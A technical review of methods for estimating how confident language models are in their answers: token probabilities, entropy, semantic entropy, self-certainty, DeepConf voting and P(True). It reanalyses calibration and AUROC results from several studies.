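*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in models that take both images and text. The model reasoned through and answered each of 200 problems several times, with all its earlier text still in context. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but after one round, the log-probabilities of later answers rose sharply toward zero. On another dataset, the more often the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer, the higher the probability of the final answer tended to be, even among wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a preregistered study. The researchers had planned to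 measure the ECE of the answer tokens, but found that once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "the answer should be: C", the probabilities of the final choice are significantly biased.

Averaging over the whole response avoids some of this, because the reasoning tokens include the points where the model could have continued differently. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong answers start together, since many responses open with similar phrases, but the average then tends to rise in right answers and fall in wrong ones. No single token stands out, so Ma and colleagues infer that the useful signal is a small difference spread over many tokens.

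### Are the whole-response scores calibrated?

For Llama-3.1-8B, length-normalized probability has a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053 on GSM8K, but an ECE of 0.457 on GSMHard. Accuracy drops from 0.824 on GSM8K to 0.350 on GSMHard, and a calibrated score would have fallen with it.

The ECEs also allow an estimate of the model's average confidence. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, and it equals that gap if all bins err in the same direction. The direction follows, in most cases, from the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Moving to the lower score reduces overconfidence and worsens underconfidence. The geometric mean had the higher ECE in only four cases, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSM8K and SVAMP, which points to underconfidence there and to overconfidence in the other eleven. Subtracting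 the ECE from accuracy in the first group and adding it in the second gives the average geometric-mean confidence:

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: implied confidence | GSMHard: accuracy | GSMHard: implied confidence | SVAMP: accuracy | SVAMP: implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
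| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Each model's implied confidence is nearly constant across datasets, varying by at most 0.05, while accuracy varies by as much as 0.56. The confidence estimates would be off if some bins had errors in the opposite direction, and the true averages would then be somewhat closer to the accuracies. But fifteen such errors would be unlikely to produce such a regular table.

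The low ECE on easy data is therefore largely due to the average confidence score happening to be close to the model's accuracy. Giving every answer from Llama-3.1-8B a constant score of 0.8 would produce an ECE of 0.024 on GSM8K, 0.45 on GSMHard and 0.027 on SVAMP. These are all slightly better than the 0.053, 0.457 and 0.057 for the arithmetic mean over the whole response.

The level of length-normalized probability probably depends on sampling settings unrelated to what the model knows. Ma and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0 with no restriction on unlikely tokens, and every other model at 0.6 or 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded. A higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens, which lowers the average. That may be why Llama-3.1-8B appears less confident than the smaller Llama model.

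GSMHard is also a particularly hard test for length-normalized probability. Its problems are worded like GSM8K's, so a model can write the solution just as fluently and make mistakes only when multiplying seven-digit numbers. The added difficulty affects only a few tokens of the response.

The same pattern appears on datasets other than GSMHard. Li and colleagues computed ECE on samples in which half of the answers were right, so an ECE of 0.436 implies an average confidence of about 0.94. For Qwen2.5-7B, the implied length-normalized probability fell only from 0.94 on MATH-500 to 0.92 on AIME25, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 9.1%. Qwen3-14B's confidence fell slightly more, from 0.87 to 0.83, as its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 27.5%. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports token-based confidence above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, with a mean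 that stayed nearly constant while accuracy varied. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, Zollo and colleagues found that the ECE of token-based scores rose substantially as accuracy fell.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

A score with a fixed average could still rank answers well. Ma and colleagues describe their whole-response scores as discriminative but give no AUROC. Their appendix does have Brier scores, which one can compare with the Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy a, which is a(1 − a):

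| Model | Dataset | Constant | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Answer only, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.228 | 0.416 | 0.299 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.154 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.190 |

On GSM8K, the whole-response scores beat the constant modestly for Llama and hardly at all for Qwen. On GSMHard they do worse than the constant because they are overconfident. Lowering every score by the average gap g between score and accuracy reduces the Brier score by g². With the ECE as the gap, Llama's Brier scores on GSMHard become 0.207 for the arithmetic mean, 0.197 for the geometric mean and 0.219 for the answer tokens. All three are below the constant's 0.228, so the scores contain some information about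 which answers are right, but even the geometric mean removes only about 14% of the constant's squared error. For Qwen, the same adjustment gives 0.148 and 0.147 for the whole response and 0.154 for the answer tokens. The constant also scores 0.154, so Qwen's saturated answer tokens contain no measurable information about correctness.

The geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response had an average AUROC of 0.738 in the study by Li and colleagues and 0.655 in the study by Zollo and colleagues, where the answer tokens alone gave 0.622. Both studies compared answers across questions, at least in part, so these figures may partly reflect how well the score tracks question difficulty. In some cases the score discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. Gemma3-27B's AUROC of 0.869 on AIME25 was among the best in the study by Li and colleagues, but its ECE was 0.406.

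### Recalibration with labelled answers

Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to each score, using separate labelled sets of 7,473 problems for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, this brought the ECEs of all four scores to between 0.055 and 0.065. Someone with labels from the right dataset therefore has little reason to choose among the scores by raw ECE rather than by discrimination. On GSM8K, the ECE of the arithmetic mean over the whole response barely changed (0.053 before, 0.054 after), because the score's level was already about right.

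Temperature scaling of the answer tokens also helped, but usually less than isotonic regression. On GSM8K, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.166 to 0.080, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.056.

When Ma and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples for Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens, about 50 were enough for large improvements on all three datasets. This is less surprising if the score hardly varies, because recalibration then mainly requires estimating the model's accuracy. Fifty random answers give that estimate a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07.

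GSMHard needed fewer calibration examples than the two easy datasets, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the number of errors in the sample. At Llama's accuracies, 50 random problems include about 32 wrong answers on GSMHard but only about nine on GSM8K. A model as accurate as Qwen3-8B-Thinking would make about two mistakes in 50 GSM8K problems, too few to show how often its confident answers are wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration examples to include more errors, though they did not test this. Such a sample would understate the model's overall accuracy unless the fitting procedure reweighted the examples.

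A recalibration fitted on one dataset or model may do harm on another. Ma and colleagues tried this with the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens:

| Fitted on | Applied to | Raw ECE | After isotonic regression | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
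| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |

Mappings learned on easy problems always helped on hard ones, but mappings learned on hard problems usually hurt on easy ones. Raw scores start near 1, so any reduction helps on hard problems, even if a mapping learned on easy ones doesn't reduce them enough. A mapping learned on hard problems lowers confidence far too much for easy ones. The fitted temperatures show the same pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B's at 1.82 on GSM8K and 2.37 on GSMHard.

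The worst result in the table came from applying Qwen's temperature scaling to Llama on GSM8K. Llama's ECE was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so the scaling must have pushed nearly every score to about 0. Qwen3-4B's fitted temperature was 3.90, more than twice Llama's. Temperature scaling acts on the logits of the entire vocabulary, and at that temperature almost all the probability presumably went to the many thousands of unlikely tokens instead of the answer.

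Zollo and colleagues recalibrated the scores without correctness labels. They drew two responses to each question and fitted isotonic regression to predict whether the answers would agree. For the geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response, this lowered average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 and barely changed AUROC (0.655 before, 0.647 after). Recalibration again transferred poorly between datasets. When they fitted the mapping on GSM8K and used it on PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, or the reverse, average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for raw scores.

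## Token entropy and the confidence of reasoning traces

Sequence likelihood and length-normalized probability use only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer. Token entropy also takes in the tokens the model could have written instead. If P_i(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i, the entropy there is

H_i = −Σ_j P_i(j) · log P_i(j)

It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Here are five distributions over an invented vocabulary of 20 tokens:

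| Distribution | Highest probability | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tokens at 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| One token at 0.491, the rest equal | 0.491 | 2.19 |
| Two tokens at 0.491, the rest at 0.001 | 0.491 | 0.82 |
| One token at 0.981, the rest at 0.001 | 0.981 | 0.15 |
| One token at 0.999981, the rest at 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.0003 |

The most likely token has the same log-probability, −0.71, in the second and third rows. Only the entropy distinguishes the second row, where that token has nineteen weak alternatives, from the third, where it has one strong alternative.

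Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is sampled, because it is the probability-weighted average of the negative log-probability over all the tokens the model might draw. In the fourth row, the program will occasionally pick one of the tokens with probability 0.001. That token's log-probability is −6.91, but the entropy is 0.15 whichever token is picked. With plain sampling at temperature 1, these differences mostly average out over a long response. Mean token entropy and the negative mean log-probability therefore get closer as the text gets longer, and mean entropy adds little to length-normalized probability.

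### From token entropies to a score for an answer

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which uses entropy to monitor deployed models, lists the mean, the maximum and the sum as ways to combine token entropies. The sum grows with every uncertain token, and the maximum also tends to grow with length, because a longer response has more chances to contain one very uncertain token. Another option is to average entropy over a sliding window of tokens and keep the highest average.

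*REWIND* (2026) compares several of these scores, computed over the full vocabulary, on repeated answers to the MATH500 problems. Mean entropy had the highest AUROC (0.746), followed by the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens (0.724) and the maximum entropy (0.677). Mean entropy was 0.177 for right answers and 0.371 for wrong ones. It was also higher for the wrong answers on 88% of the questions that had both right and wrong answers, so differences in difficulty between questions can't be the whole explanation.

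The mean entropy of a reasoning trace depends mostly on a minority of its tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports on 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the tokens with the highest entropy were mainly transition words, where the model moves to another line of thought. Mean entropy may therefore depend a good deal on how often a model makes these transitions.

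### One answer in many wordings

High entropy can also come from a choice between wordings. When asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. The entropy of the first token is then 0.69 nats, although the model always gives the same answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy as a remedy. It is an entropy over meanings, and one computes it in three steps:

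1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model trained to recognize implication makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and take the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

In their worked example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning, so the entropy would stay at 0.94.

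A sample never contains every possible answer, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −log p(c | x) over the groups they found. They call this estimator unbiased, but the printed formula weights every group equally, which would make the Paris example 1.20 instead of 0.33. An unbiased estimate has to average over the sampled answers, so that a meaning that appears nine times counts nine times.

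"Semantic Uncertainty" tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from 2022, with ten answers per question. For the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 0.77 on CoQA (questions about a passage). Counting the distinct meanings among the ten answers gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

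Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, repeated the test with chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.698 for P(True). Naive entropy ignores meaning, but it is also computed over ten whole sampled answers, using their length-normalized probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how semantic entropy performs against token entropy from a single answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes that comparison, and in one set of its results mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.672 and semantic entropy 0.806.

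Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that ignores token probabilities and uses only the share of sampled answers in each group. It performed about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from sampling and grouping, which can be done without access to log-probabilities.

Ten answers need up to 45 comparisons of meaning, but Kuhn and colleagues found that comparing answers takes little compute next to generating them. Drawing ten samples is practical when answers are short, but may not be for a reasoning model. The small model that Mallappa tested wrote an average of 3,761 tokens per MATH500 response, so ten samples would take almost 38,000 tokens.

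Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in different groups and marked a correct answer as doubtful.

Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, a more serious limitation that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, they form one group and the entropy is zero. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi cites, tested repeated errors separately from errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 on the varying errors and 0.461 on the repeated ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

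This limitation probably matters more for reasoning models, because in all ten of Althoubi's pairings of a dataset with a Qwen3 model, wrong answers matched more often when thinking was on.

### Self-certainty

Entropy gives tokens of very low probability almost no weight, because it multiplies each log-probability by the probability itself. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, tried giving all V tokens in the vocabulary equal weight. Self-certainty averages the result over the n positions of a response:

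Self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V · P_i(j))

At each position, self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from a flat distribution to the model's. For the five distributions in the table, it is 0, 0.48, 3.29, 3.57 and 10.13. It hardly distinguishes a tie between two leading tokens (3.29) from a clear favourite (3.57), although their entropies are 0.82 and 0.15. But it nearly triples between the last two rows, while the probability of the top token barely changes. Self-certainty can therefore still vary when the probabilities of the chosen tokens are all close to 1, but it mostly measures how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

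Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with entropy, perplexity and other measures on a set of mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew up to 64 responses to each problem and returned the one that the measure ranked highest. Only selection by self-certainty kept improving up to 64 responses, while selection by the others levelled off or got worse after 16. Selecting by perplexity often returned responses that never reached an answer, for instance because the model had begun to repeat itself, which makes text very predictable.

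Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than majority voting. On the MATH dataset with 64 responses, it got 56.7% right and voting got 63.4%. Choosing the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty was far worse. Its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 responses to 32.9% with 64, presumably because a larger sample more often contains an odd response with a very high score.

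Kang and colleagues combine self-certainty with voting by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and a larger p gives more weight to the most confident responses. At the best setting, p = 1.2, accuracy on MATH was 64.1%. Averaged over four datasets, the best setting gave 56.5%, against 56.2% for majority voting, which is a small gain given that p was chosen using the results. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where votes can't be counted because no two responses match. There it did better than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

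### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, applied a similar measure to reasoning traces, the long texts that reasoning models write on the way to an answer. Their method, DeepConf, starts from the token confidence

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j), summed over the k most likely tokens

A higher C means more confidence, because when the top token takes nearly all the probability, the other tokens in the list have very negative log-probabilities, which make C large. If k were the whole vocabulary, the average of C over a trace would equal self-certainty plus the constant log V. Their code uses k = 20, so C can be computed exactly from an interface that returns the top 20 log-probabilities, whereas entropy computed from the same list only approximates the entropy of the full distribution.

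An average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore average C over sliding windows of, typically, 2,048 tokens, and score a trace in one of three ways:

- Lowest group confidence is the average in the least confident window.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the mean over the least confident tenth of the windows.
- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

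Once all the traces for a problem are complete, DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of them and takes a vote in which each trace counts in proportion to its confidence. Fu and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, drawing 512 traces per problem and repeating each trial 64 times. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

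| Model and dataset | Majority vote | Weighted by mean, no filter | Top 10% by mean | Top 10% by lowest group | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
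| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

Weighting alone barely changed accuracy, probably because the weights are too similar. The code's default stopping threshold is 17, and a trace with a confidence of 18 counts only 6% more than one with 17. Filtering had a larger effect, raising accuracy in some cases and lowering it in others. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer, and they recommend keeping 90% of traces where stability matters more than the average gain. But that setting averaged at most 83.4%, nearly the same as a plain vote.

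The best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025, is an improvement from 97.0%, or only about one of the competition's 30 problems. Newer models have since overtaken all of these benchmarks, so the scores are now useful only for comparing voting methods on the same traces.

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping weak traces early. It first completes 16 traces for the problem and sets a threshold from their lowest group confidences. In the strict version, the threshold is the level that only the top 10% of these traces reach. It then abandons any new trace as soon as the average over its current window falls below the threshold, and it stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut the tokens from 323 million to 49 million, a saving of 84.7%, with an accuracy of 97.9%. (The abstract gives 99.9% and 84.7% in one sentence, but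 the two figures come from different procedures.)

Much of the saving comes from the 95% rule, which has little to do with token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, generating all 512 traces per problem took 200 million tokens. Abandoning traces early reduced this to 140 million in the strict version and 194 million in the lenient version, which keeps 90% of traces. Adding the 95% rule reduced the totals to 66 million and 88 million, respectively. Plain majority voting could use the same rule, but in the comparison it always generates all 512 traces.

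### Tests on reasoning models in 2026

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines why entropy in reasoning should track correctness, given that a model computes it without reference to the truth. According to the paper, many studies rely on this link without explaining it.

Several papers link token entropy to the correctness of reasoning traces. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy jumps where a reasoning error begins and stays higher in the faulty steps that follow. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that entropy declined during correct traces and ended lower than in incorrect ones for five models on four datasets, though the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 base models on two of the datasets. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the slope of the entropy along a trace, and how closely the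 entropy follows a straight line, help to distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Entropy is less useful for comparing models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Failed traces had higher entropy under all six training objectives, but overall token entropy did not consistently rank the models by performance. One reason is that entropy is also high when a model can solve a problem in several valid ways.

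Response length may explain part of the link between entropy and correctness. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, and *PEAR* (2025) reports that average entropy rises with response length across reasoning models. An AUROC such as the 0.746 in *REWIND* may therefore partly reflect response length.

Mallappa found that average confidence predicted nothing beyond length, and the same holds for DeepConf's lowest group confidence. Among answers to the same problem, removing the effect of length lowered its AUROC from 0.585 to 0.486 on MATH500 and from 0.625 to 0.520 on GSM8K. Lowest group confidence depends on length partly because token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace gives the window average more chances to reach a new low. Mallappa showed this within single traces on MATH500, where the lowest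 window average fell by 0.74 as the opening stretch grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps the same values, reduced this drop to 0.15.

In Mallappa's simulations, early stopping did no better than drawing fewer traces. With half the compute of 16 full traces, drawing fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, and the best confidence-based stopping rule gave 88.4%. The model was small, and many of its traces were shorter than one window, so the result may not hold for the larger models and harder problems that Fu and colleagues used.

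Tests of DeepConf's scores on other tasks and budgets have mostly found small gains. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used 128 traces per question, the scores changed the result of majority voting only marginally, except when a filter kept just 10% of the traces. That left about 13 traces to vote, compared with 51 in the original experiments. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested DeepConf on models that carry out tasks on websites. On one benchmark, the best version of DeepConf succeeded on 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

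*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) is more favourable. Its voting method, which accounts for how confidence changes along a trace, beat majority voting by 5.4%, DeepConf's whole-trace average by 4.8% and DeepConf's filtered tail score by 1.7%, averaged over models and datasets. The tail score was therefore well ahead of majority voting and the whole-trace average only slightly ahead, much as in the original experiments.

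## P(True) in Anthropic's 2022 self-evaluation experiments

Sequence likelihood, length-normalized probability and token entropy all come from probabilities the model computes while it writes an answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the label "True", rather than "False", after reading the finished answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested it at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Because this probability is assigned to a label, it isn't divided among different wordings of a correct answer, and each wording can have a P(True) near 1.

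### From an answer to a probability

The model first answers a question in the ordinary way. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and then put the question and the answer into a second prompt of this form (with an invented question here):

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

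The model doesn't have to write anything more. A program reads the probabilities of the labels A and B at the next position and, in the version that Ma and colleagues use, normalizes them:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has a log-probability of −0.26 and B has −1.90, their probabilities are 0.771 and 0.150, and P(True) is 0.771 / (0.771 + 0.150), or 0.84. The difference between the log-probabilities gives the same result, since σ(−0.26 + 1.90) = σ(1.64) = 0.84. The calculation needs both labels, which is a problem if an interface lists only a few tokens and omits one label.

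Normalization can also hide a prompt that didn't work. If A had a probability of 0.020 and B had 0.004, P(True) would still be 0.83, even though the model assigned 97.6% of the probability to tokens other than A and B.

### Calibration on questions with listed options

Kadavath and colleagues used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. A model they had tuned with RLHF looked badly calibrated until they adjusted its temperature. P(True) comes from a question with two options, so they first checked calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions. These came from BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks), MMLU (exam subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logic).

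The larger models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model has to write out the text of its chosen option. Listing the options keeps probability from being split among different wordings of one answer, and a letter is a single token. Calibration also improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt instead of none. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

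A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by comparing the options, without knowing whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. They then had the model label one proposed answer at a time as true or false, showing each question once with the correct option and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was also well calibrated on this task, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

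### Judging the model's own answers

For self-evaluation, the models answered questions from five sources: TriviaQA, Lambada (supplying a missing word in a passage), arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval. They judged whole written solutions for GSM8K and whole programs for HumanEval.

Models probably judge their own answers less accurately than options written by people, because they assign high probability to many of their own answers. When models judged one another's answers, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones if the answers came from smaller models.

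Kadavath and colleagues first used a fixed prompt with six worked examples, three true and three false. It was the first prompt they tried, and they didn't optimize it. The largest model's P(True) scores were noticeably different for right and wrong answers, but they were poorly calibrated. Typical scores were close to 0.5. On arithmetic, nearly all scores were above 0.5, so discarding answers that scored below that would have removed almost none of them.

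Putting twenty judged examples from the same task into the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. This resembles the effect of recalibration, perhaps because the examples' correctness labels show the model roughly how often such answers are right. P(True)'s calibration therefore depended on labelled data from the task.

Showing the model several sampled answers also improved its judgments. The researchers drew five answers to a question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". This helped a good deal on the three tasks with short answers and less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Kadavath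 and colleagues compare the method to self-consistency, because the prompt shows how often each answer comes up. Combining the five samples with twenty examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

Brier scores are a poor guide to the effect of model size in these experiments. Small models got almost every GSM8K and HumanEval problem wrong, so assigning a P(True) near 0 to every answer gave a very good Brier score.

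A more practical test is to keep only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 and measure their accuracy. For the 52-billion-parameter model, these answers were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and the advantage grew with model size. On HumanEval and GSM8K, the fixed prompt did better in this test than the twenty examples, possibly because the answers are long.

The baseline in this test is a random sample at temperature 1, which makes the gain look larger than it might otherwise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6 and two wrong answers with probability 0.2 each. If P(True) matches these probabilities, keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 raises accuracy from 60% to 100%. Always taking the most likely answer would do the same without a second prompt. If the most likely answer were wrong, the threshold would keep only that wrong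 answer. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from discarding unlucky samples rather than catching mistakes the model would repeat.

P(True) has an advantage over entropy when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer distribution from 200 samples per question. On HumanEval, entropy's AUROC fell as the models got larger, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked. P(True) judges one program at a time, so this variety need not lower its AUROC.

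### P(IK), which needs no proposed answer

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also introduces P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. P(True) is instead the probability that one particular answer is correct. Owain Evans suggested to the researchers the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these integers are composite, so a model that picks one at random has a P(IK) of about 0.75. P(True) should be near 1 if it picked 91, which is composite, and near 0 if it picked 97, which is prime.

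P(IK) also requires training. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model, sampled 30 answers to each training question, and fine-tuned the model to predict whether a sample would be right. Because P(IK) comes from this added output, users cannot compute it from the log-probabilities that an interface returns. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.624 on GSM8K. P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

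### When judging is easier than answering

Kadavath and colleagues connect the growing benefit of self-evaluation with the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model writing a long solution must also produce the first steps before it has worked out the later ones, and one sampling error can spoil the result, whereas a model evaluating a solution has all of it as input.

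Recalling a fact offers no such advantage. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then judge it correct, because both steps rely on the same error.

Experiments with other confidence measures suggest that this limitation is real. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports on multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders. Where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, accuracy was 4% to 7%, but every measure of confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Listing sampled answers in the prompt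 would presumably make P(True) worse in such cases, since the list would contain only the wrong answer.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open-weight models to rate answers without saying who had written them. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers the model itself had given earlier.

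### P(True) on newer models

Developers seldom publish calibration results for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Much of the newer evidence on P(True) comes from outside researchers working with small open-weight models.

Ma and colleagues tested it on their three sets of arithmetic word problems, in two forms. The standard form starts a new prompt that contains the question and the full response. The other form stays in the same context and simply adds the true-or-false question after the response. These are the ECEs:

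| Model | GSM8K: new prompt | GSM8K: same context | GSMHard: new prompt | GSMHard: same context | SVAMP: new prompt | SVAMP: same context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.465 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.251 | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.241 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.183 | 0.168 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
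| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.285 | 0.287 | 0.058 | 0.056 |

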